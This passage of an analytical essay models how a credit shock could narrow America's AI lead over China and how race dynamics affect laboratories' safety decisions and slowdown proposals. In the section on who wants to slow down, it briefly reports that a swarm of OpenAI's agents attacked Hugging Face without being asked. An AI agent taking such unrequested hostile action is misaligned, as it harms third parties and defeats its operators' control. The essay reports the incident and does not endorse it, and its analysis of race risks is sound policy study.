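Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not research labour, limits progress. If AI systems could do most of the research with little extra compute for experiments, s could stay high even if spending stayed flat. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow progress "somewhat", and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. If that happened, the country with the better models would benefit first, and a shock might remove little of its lead.

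The American lead depends on the best American model, so which laboratories slow down matters as much as how much they slow. If a shock stopped OpenAI from expanding but not Google, which is much richer, s would stay close to 1 as long as Google could match what OpenAI would have built. s would fall to 0.7 only if even the best-funded laboratories slowed down.

### When the slowdown would start

The model counts time from when American progress slows, which could be years after lenders pull back. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough estimates of the delays between deciding to invest and having working compute.

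| What a laboratory needs | Approximate investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Chips to buy | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The largest projects depend most on borrowed money and take the longest to affect anyone's models. If lenders refused to fund a very large site in early 2027, the laboratory that planned to use it would be without that compute in 2029 or 2030.

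Training adds a further delay. Whitfill and colleagues leave it out, though they acknowledge that time passes between getting compute and deploying a model. They expect the pace of algorithmic progress to adjust within months. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a better algorithm improves a model only after a company uses compute to train with it. A company with a tenth of the compute can do this only a tenth as fast, so estimates that apply every new algorithm to old training runs understate the slowdown.

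A shock could slow China before it slows America. A Chinese start-up that rents its chips can cut back within weeks of running out of money, while American laboratories would still be receiving chips they ordered in 2026. If China lost a tenth of its pace for a year before America slowed at all, the American lead would first grow from 6 months to 7.2. A half-dependent China would then need eight months of American slowdown at s = 0.7, with no further direct damage, to bring the lead back to 6 months.

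### How much China depends on American models

If Chinese developers learn from American models, a slowdown in America also slows them. The clearest route is distillation, and the strongest claims about it come from Americans. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic concluded that rapid Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

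In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse six Chinese developers of such campaigns, describe distillation as the core of the developers' strategy, and say it significantly shortened development times. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes DeepSeek as still "extraordinarily dependent" on American technology, including chips.

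These accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and supports export controls, and the agencies work for the government that imposes them. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, which is puzzling because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Only later versions of those models could have been trained on its outputs.

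China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and said distillation was common practice worldwide, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's models.

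An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The reporters noted that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. These accounts are all evidence against a d of zero, but none includes an estimate of d.

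Compute data provide a rough check. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) compares the largest training runs of 2025 and reports that xAI's Grok 4 used about 33 times as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. On Whitfill and colleagues' slope, a 33-fold difference would make the time horizon about five times as long, which is roughly 16 months of progress at the 2019–2025 rate. The measured average lag is seven months, so something other than compute seems to close about nine months of the gap, although a faster doubling time would reduce that figure. Distillation or Chinese engineering could explain the difference.

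Luong's evidence supports the claim about engineering. Chinese developers publish most of their models openly, and DeepSeek popularised the large-scale use of "mixture of experts", a design that saves compute by activating only part of a model for each task. Leading developers everywhere now use it. American developers would keep borrowing DeepSeek's ideas if America slowed. But d also covers Chinese use of American research papers and open-weight models. For example, DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Llama 3, from the American company Meta.

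A d between 0.3 and 0.6 seems reasonable, though this is a judgement. With s at 0.7 and no direct damage to China, that range would leave the distance at 3.5 to 4.6 months after a year.

A shock could affect China quickly or slowly. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The security agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). If the agencies are right, American progress reached a Chinese model within about five weeks. Given its size, K3 probably began training well before June, so the Fable 5 data can only have shaped the last stages of training.

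Chinese developers could keep learning for months from stronger American models that already exist. If the American slowdown affected them only after they had caught up with those models, a China half dependent on American models would be 3.3 months behind after a year instead of 4.2.

Dependence matters most when the gap is nearly closed, because a follower eventually runs out of things to copy. If half of China's progress came from following America, its pace at the frontier would fall to 0.5, below America's 0.7. The gap would level off before it closed, so the 40 months in the table are too optimistic for China. To overtake, China would need 1 − d − h to be greater than s. With d at 0.5 and no direct damage, American progress would have to fall below half its old pace. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the argument more bluntly in September, saying "they can never get ahead of us".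 The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Neither outcome is inevitable, since Chinese developers could put more effort into original research as they found less to copy.

### A one-year shock that reverses

Suppose American progress runs at 0.7 times its old pace for a year and then returns to that pace, while China also recovers. The two countries then advance at the same speed, so the capability gap stays where the shock left it. The US would regain its full lead only by progressing faster than before. In the last column of the table, American progress runs at 1.3 times its old pace in the second year, and China gains as much from this speedup as it lost from the slowdown.

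| Assumption about China | Distance at the end of the shock | A year later, at the old American pace | A year later, after a full American rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.4 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Half dependent | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Half dependent and directly hit | 5.4 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The 7.2 figure is based on the assumption that Chinese developers never make up the progress they lose directly to the shock. Under that assumption, a short shock could leave America further ahead than it was at the start.

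The calendar lag would also mislead people after the recovery. If America returned to its old pace, a half-dependent China would still be 6.0 months behind when the shock ended, but 4.2 months behind four months later. Commentators might credit a Chinese breakthrough, when Chinese developers were only repeating the progress America had made during its slow year.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, capability depends on how much compute a laboratory has, so a laboratory that returned to its old compute trend would eventually return to its old capability trend. After a long shock, though, lead times would delay the recovery. A laboratory that regained access to credit at the end of 2027 and ordered a very large data centre would probably get it in 2030.

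## What a smaller lead does to safety decisions

A developer with a long lead can hold a model back for a month of testing and still release it first. If a credit shock shortened the lead, the same delay would be more likely to let a rival release first. In the simplest models of technology races, a leader therefore takes more risk as its nearest rival gets closer. The follower may take more or less risk as it catches up, depending on how badly it wants to win and how far behind it starts.

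### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level p between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner builds a successful AI with probability p and causes a disaster with probability 1 − p.

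A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level p, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below p − Δ, so winning is worth about p − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth p(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability p. Overtaking pays only if p is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

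p = Δ / e

up to the maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
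| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous if they know every team's capability or none, not even their own. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. The race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, but this is hardly an option for laboratories that publish benchmark scores.

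### A credit shock in the basic model

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes capability in this model as how fast a company could build the technology with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. A credit shock lowers the capability of any company that needs to borrow.

If the shock weakens only the leader, its lead shrinks and it cuts safety in proportion. In the previous section's middle case, a year of slower American progress reduces a six-month lead over China to 4.2 months. If the model's units worked like months, a leader with a safety level of 0.6 would cut it to 0.42, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 58%. These numbers illustrate the formula and are not estimates of real danger. A leader whose lead is greater than e already takes full precautions and could lose some of that lead without cutting safety.

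A shock that weakened both countries equally would leave the lead unchanged, so it wouldn't affect safety if everyone's capabilities were public. If each team knew only its own capability, x, it would choose a safety level of p = x/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams. With two teams and e = 1, a fall in capability from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers a team's safety level from 0.4 to 0.3. A worldwide shock could therefore make both sides more reckless without changing the gap between them.

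The closest rival to the leading American laboratory is usually another American laboratory. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but their reasoning also works if enmity varies. The leader's safety level is then the smallest value of Δ/e among its rivals, where Δ is its lead over a rival and e is that rival's enmity.

Suppose an American rival trails the leader by 0.1 with an enmity of 0.25, which allows the leader a safety level of 0.4. A Chinese rival trails by 0.4 with an enmity of 0.8, which allows 0.5. The lower limit applies, so the leader's safety level is 0.4. If a shock cut the Chinese gap by 30%, the Chinese limit and the leader's safety level would both fall to 0.35. If the shock instead bankrupted the American rival and left the Chinese gap unchanged, the leader's safety level could rise to 0.5. So a shock that removes competitors can make the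 leader safer even while China catches up.

### When the leader can still lose

In the basic model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If one state's score is higher by g, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × g))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10.

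More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting safety raises the chance of winning by more. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety sharply when they learn that they are close. In the main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

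The danger of a smaller American lead over China depends on how much a few months' advantage in AI is worth. If Chinese developers can learn from a new American model within weeks, a lead of a few months is worth little, and losing some of it shouldn't change safety much. If the first company to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead, the same few months would matter a great deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger. A credit shock that began with doubts about AI might reduce that hype, which would partly offset the effect of a smaller lead.

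In another version of the model, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. Each state then has less reason to be careful, since the other side gets part of the benefit. This version fits AI better than a race in which only the winner builds anything, because laboratories in both countries release new models every few months, so a reckless follower can cause harm without taking the lead.

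### When a follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose when to deploy a technology and how carefully. Each state gains knowledge by chance over time. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

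The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster. The table uses them in a simplified single round with made-up probabilities, and assumes the leader wins if the follower's gamble has no effect.

| Follower | Chance that gambling wins | Chance of disaster | Enmity | Value of waiting | Value of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind, bitter rival | 5% | 10% | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.61 |
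| Closer, bitter rival | 30% | 10% | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.46 |
| Closer, milder rival | 30% | 10% | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.22 |

Only the closer, bitter rival risks deploying a powerful system it understands less well. If it caught up completely, it could deploy an equally powerful system that it understood better, so the risk would fall again. The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* follows the same pattern. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower holds back until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a gap. When enmity is high and the follower is capable, a race with a gap can be more dangerous than a tie.

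A shock that narrowed the American lead without closing it would make China a stronger follower. If enmity is high, that may be more dangerous than either a large gap or a tie. If enmity is moderate, most of the added danger would come later, when China caught up. Nobody has measured enmity between the two countries on the model's scale, so the model can't show which case applies.

The leader may also deploy early to end the race before a desperate follower causes a disaster. With three players and moderate values of enmity and follower capability, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader. That arrangement looks most like today's, with American laboratories near the front and a Chinese developer behind.

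A smaller gap may also affect whether rivals can agree not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a deal in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the deal prevents a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A credit shock could move the US and China into or out of that range.

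### What the models leave out

Stafford and colleagues assume that research advances at a fixed rate and that effort costs nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues take budgets as given and assume that no state can leave the race. A credit shock would change all of these conditions by slowing research, raising its cost and forcing some companies to stop. The two newer models also describe governments competing for military advantage. A company that finishes second can still make money, so its enmity is probably lower than that of a state that fears for its security.

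A shock could also reduce spending on safety directly. Safety research uses scarce computing power and brings in little revenue, so a laboratory that is short of cash has the same reason to cut it as other long-term research. But slower progress gives safety researchers more time. If American progress ran at 0.7 times its old pace, a laboratory that cut its safety budget by 20% would still do about 14% more safety work for each step in capability, while one that cut it by half would do about 29% less. This calculation assumes that safety work accumulates steadily, which may be wrong for problems that researchers can study only in the newest models.

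Less safety research could make developers more cautious if it left them with models they knew to be dangerous. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity set at 0.3, both sides always deploy their most powerful version when each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the trailing side holds back while it is behind, and above 20% the leader does too. This effect requires both sides to know the risk, and a laboratory that spent less on testing would be less likely to know it.

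### Safety commitments that depend on a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping its models' risks at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if it couldn't. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced that promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do.

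Anthropic's reasoning is close to that of the race models. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes another reason for the policy change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it.

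Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, took significant responsibility for moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The old promise was therefore weaker than many readers thought.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out three commitments.

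| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
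| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The promise in the first row gets weaker as rivals get closer. A credit shock that slowed Anthropic but not China could end the duty to delay just when Anthropic's most powerful models needed more testing. "Competitor" also covers American companies, so a shock that crippled OpenAI and the other American laboratories could instead give Anthropic a clear lead and keep the duty in force.

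The policy doesn't put a number of months on "soon" or "significant lead". In the previous section's middle case, China would need about 4.9 months at the end of the shock year to reach America's level at that time, down from 6 months before the shock. Anthropic would have to decide whether five months counts as "soon". Because Anthropic would pay for a delay and also judges whether its lead is large enough to require one, it has an incentive much like the one GovAI describes in the old policy.

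A shock could also delay when the promise applies. Anthropic would count a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research seemed to be doubling the pace of AI progress. In July the company clarified that the second test would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it much faster than it would be without them. If a shortage of computing power offset the gains from automated research, Anthropic could have models that greatly speed up its work without meeting the second test.

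Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and under the July policy it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. A smaller lead would remove Anthropic's obligation to pause but not its freedom to do so, at a time when pausing would have greater downsides.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A smaller US lead over China would make such a release more likely, because Chinese developers release the weights of many of their best models, and users can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves.

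### Whether closeness has changed behaviour

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 338 people played companies in two-player races. In each round, Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The maximum risk of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

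The researchers predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would explain who played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of a person playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just done so.

The effect of falling behind is less certain. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also disappeared when a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The experiment did not include a shared disaster, since a player's risks threatened only that player's own earnings. It is better evidence that rivals copy each other's recklessness than that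 a narrowing gap makes them reckless.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower gave little priority to the speed of the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The first American satellite followed four months later. In the same period, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and America built its own quickly. By 1961, America had learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

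America nevertheless had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the scientists and officials building the first atomic bomb kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Fear of a close rival seems to be a better explanation for why these races sped up than for why they continued. If the same is true of AI, a developer that cut its testing when China seemed close might not restore it when the lead grew again. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases are a weak test of it.

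Safety decisions depend more on how large people believe the lead is than on its true size. A credit shock would make the lead harder to judge, because the lag between American and Chinese release dates might not fall until American progress had recovered. Laboratories that watched release dates might therefore cut safety only after the lead had stopped shrinking.

The clearest recent test came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to put China close behind the best American laboratories. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring forward some releases. His statement is direct evidence that R1 affected OpenAI's plans, though not that it affected safety. OpenAI released o3-mini four days after the statement, but Altman had already said in December that it would come out around the end of January.

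In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to check new models from months to days, under pressure to keep its competitive edge. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. The timing fits the idea that closer competition reduces safety work, but the pressure could have come from Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI rather than DeepSeek.

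## The race with China as an argument for rescue and against slowing

Some leaders of American AI companies now want the industry to slow down so that safety work can catch up. Their opponents usually answer by pointing to China. The argument has three premises:

1. China would not slow down in return.
2. The American lead is small and worth keeping.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks of going fast.

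The same premises support a federal rescue of AI companies in a credit shock. The US lead would shrink whether companies slowed down by choice or because they couldn't borrow, so anyone who opposes a deliberate slowdown to protect that lead should also worry about one caused by a credit shock.

### Who wants to slow down

In late July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Institute for Progress (IFP) later put the signatures above 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, the blogger Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers want the tools ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary, but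 they aren't asking for one yet, Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This is the letter's strongest point, because a country without such tools couldn't slow down safely even in an emergency.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing now because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked. He wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company, limits on pace that companies in democracies agree on, and then coordination with China. He believes that an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the danger.

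Amodei also wants to keep the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his conditions: limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), proposes a law that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. He still calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A slowdown that held back poorer rivals would help Anthropic, but most of its compute bills are fixed, so slower revenue growth would endanger it.

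Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. In September he agreed publicly with Amodei. OpenAI relies on Oracle and CoreWeave for computing power, so a credit shock might slow it anyway. A limit on the whole industry would at least slow its rivals too.

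Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, noting that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. In his view, a careful company can hold back a risky model without an agreement. But the company needs enough money to wait, and Meta has more than most.

### Who doesn't

President Trump replied to Amodei that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead nothing else would matter, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Their strongest argument is that the first country to automate AI research might gain a lead that no other country could close. A delay would then risk a permanent loss for a temporary gain in safety. AI investment has also kept the American economy growing this year, so slowing it would soon reduce jobs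 and income, while the benefits of slowing are harder to see. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, also objected. In discussing his reply, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* considers whether product-liability law already makes developers careful enough and how many cancer cures an 18-month pause would delay.

Chinese officials support safety talks but distrust the American proposals. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The complaint has some merit, because Amodei asks China to join a slowdown while America denies it the best chips. An agreement on those terms would keep China in second place. Peng Wensheng's view that China already invests too little in AI gives Chinese economists another reason to resist.

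### Whether China would slow too

"China would not slow down" can mean that Beijing wouldn't order its developers to slow, or that the developers would keep their pace whatever happened in America. Chinese developers who learn from American models could slow down even if Beijing refused every request to order a slowdown.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. Following therefore shortens China's lag by about seven months, close to the nine that the comparison of compute left unexplained. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind the leader to save energy. Drafting includes distilling American models, copying methods that American laboratories have already proved, reading their research and stealing their secrets. If American laboratories held new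 models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the true gap might not change much. The article concludes that America could regulate its own developers without waiting for a deal with China.

MTS Live's *America First* reaches a similar conclusion but calls it speculation. It suggests measuring what share of each non-American release comes from the public capabilities of American models, a figure nobody has published.

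A credit shock would provide some evidence on whether China would race ahead if America slowed, because it would slow American laboratories without any agreement. If Chinese progress then slowed too, the claim that China would race ahead would look weaker. But the shock would also hurt Chinese start-ups directly, so the best test would be developers whose funding held up, such as those at Tencent and Alibaba. If their progress slowed as American releases became less frequent, and their chip supply hadn't changed, the likely reason would be dependence on America. Since existing projects will mostly go ahead, this evidence probably won't arrive before 2028.

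We would learn much less from a shock about whether Beijing would agree to slow down, because nobody would have offered it anything in return. If Beijing invested more while American companies struggled, that would show that China takes advantage of a rival's trouble, as most governments would. Beijing might still accept a deal that bound both sides.

The New Indian Express describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a trailing country stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when its chip supply falls. If the model is right, incidents like the Hugging Face attack would affect Beijing's decision whether to keep racing more than anything in the bond market.

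### How much time the lead can buy

The simple model of the lead gives a rough answer to how long America could slow down alone. With no direct damage to China, every month that America spends at a pace s delays its progress by 1 − s months and costs (1 − d)(1 − s) months of lead, where d is the share of Chinese progress that depends on America. Dividing one by the other gives the total delay available before the lead runs out:

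delay = L / (1 − d)

L is the lead in months. The pace s cancels out, so a gentle slowdown and a complete stop produce the same delay, but the gentle slowdown takes longer. The last column shows how much of the lead would remain after a credit shock cut American progress to 0.7 of its old pace for a year.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on America (d) | Delay available with a six-month lead | Delay still available after the shock |
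|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 months | 2.4 months |
| 0.3 | 8.6 months | 5.0 months |
| 0.5 | 12.0 months | 8.4 months |
| 0.6 | 15.0 months | 11.4 months |

The shock shortens America's lead by 3.6 months in every row of the table, because 12 months at 0.7 of the old pace produces only 8.4 months of progress. The smaller lead strengthens the case for guarding what remains. But the delay is wasted only if nobody uses it for safety work.

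A six-month lead allows Amodei's extra year only if about half of Chinese progress depends on America, and two years only if three-quarters does. The model leaves out the fact that a follower runs out of things to copy as it catches up, so it somewhat understates the time available to his plan when this share, d, is high.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees with the opponents of slowing that America's lead is short, but he draws the opposite conclusion in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead would allow, so America needs China's agreement. He would have America pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate hard. If that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he would have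 America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

If he is right about how many years are needed, a credit shock changes little, because 12 months and 8.4 months are both far too short. The shock matters most for plans like Amodei's, which need about as much time as America might have.

### Chips, not pace

Another reply is that America's lead comes mainly from its chips, so it can slow down without losing that lead as long as it keeps its advantage in chips. Amodei argued in a ChinaTalk interview in February 2025 that export controls would give America a margin over China, and that it could use part of that margin for safety. In an essay on scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and credits export controls with defending America's lead in it.

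Estimates of how compute affects progress give this some support. Measurements by Whitfill and colleagues imply that halving the compute used to train a model sets it back by about three months of progress at the 2019–2025 rate. If America has about ten times China's compute, its laboratories could give up half and still have about five times as much as China's. The three-month estimate leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, so the actual delay would be longer.

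A credit shock is worse for the US lead than a deliberate slowdown of the same size, because it reduces the number of chips. A laboratory that slows under a rule keeps its data centres and can speed up again when the rule ends, while one that loses its financing may wait two or three years for a new site. If a credit shock removed only a month or two of the lead, a planned slowdown of the same size would probably remove less.

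Someone could consistently support rescuing data centres and slowing development of the models trained in them, but few people in the debate seem to hold both views. Those who want to protect data-centre construction usually oppose limits on the pace of AI development, and many who want limits are glad to see less construction.

### Whether losing the lead would be worse

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead covers, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and government finances also matter. He doubts that America would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

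Bauschard's objection is strongest when the lead at stake is a few months in ordinary products, which customers may hardly notice. It is weaker if the first country to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead, but nobody yet knows whether that is possible.

A credit shock doesn't settle that, but it changes the comparison. The shock would slow progress and so lower the risks of speed, which leaves less to gain from slowing further. A Western recession would also damage the industries and public finances on Bauschard's list. A rescue that spent a lot of public money to protect a few months of model progress could leave America weaker overall, even if it kept its lead in AI.

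### A slump in both countries

Slowing down sacrifices less progress when companies can't afford to go fast. Suppose laboratories in both countries planned to quadruple their compute in a year and their governments agreed to let it only double. Progress would fall to about half its original pace. If a credit shock had already cut progress to 70% of the original pace, the agreement would reduce it by only a further 20 percentage points instead of 50, a 60% smaller loss. A limit above what either side could reach during the slump would have no effect at first, but it would start to restrict companies in the recovery, when they would be tempted to race.

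This works only if both countries are in trouble. If the shock slowed American progress but not China's, America would give up 0.2 under the agreement and China 0.5, so China would have little reason to sign. Share prices fell in both countries in the autumn sell-off, but Tencent still plans to spend heavily. So far, the companies that do most of the building would still give up nearly as much by holding back as they would have before.

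Companies short of cash may also be more eager to move fast, because a better model brings in customers and new investors. Laboratories with fixed compute bills can't save money by leaving their chips idle.

A slump wouldn't solve the problem of checking compliance either. Amodei offers the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for limiting how fast AI improves itself. The New Indian Express replies that SALT limited missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. A limit on the number of chips would be easier to check, though some chips would still be smuggled.

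### From "no bailout" to government stakes

The argument over rescue began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for its data-centre borrowing. She soon withdrew the word, and Altman said OpenAI didn't want government guarantees. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be no federal bailout. He said America had at least five major frontier developers, and if one failed, the others would take its place.

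Sacks's argument is good if a single laboratory fails, because the American lead depends on the best laboratory, not on how many there are. It is much weaker if a shock hits all the laboratories or the suppliers they share. Later that month he warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that the country couldn't "afford to go backwards". The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign page, quotes those words as a sign that the White House would support the industry after all.

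| Form of support | What has happened | What it could do in a credit shock |
|---|---|---|
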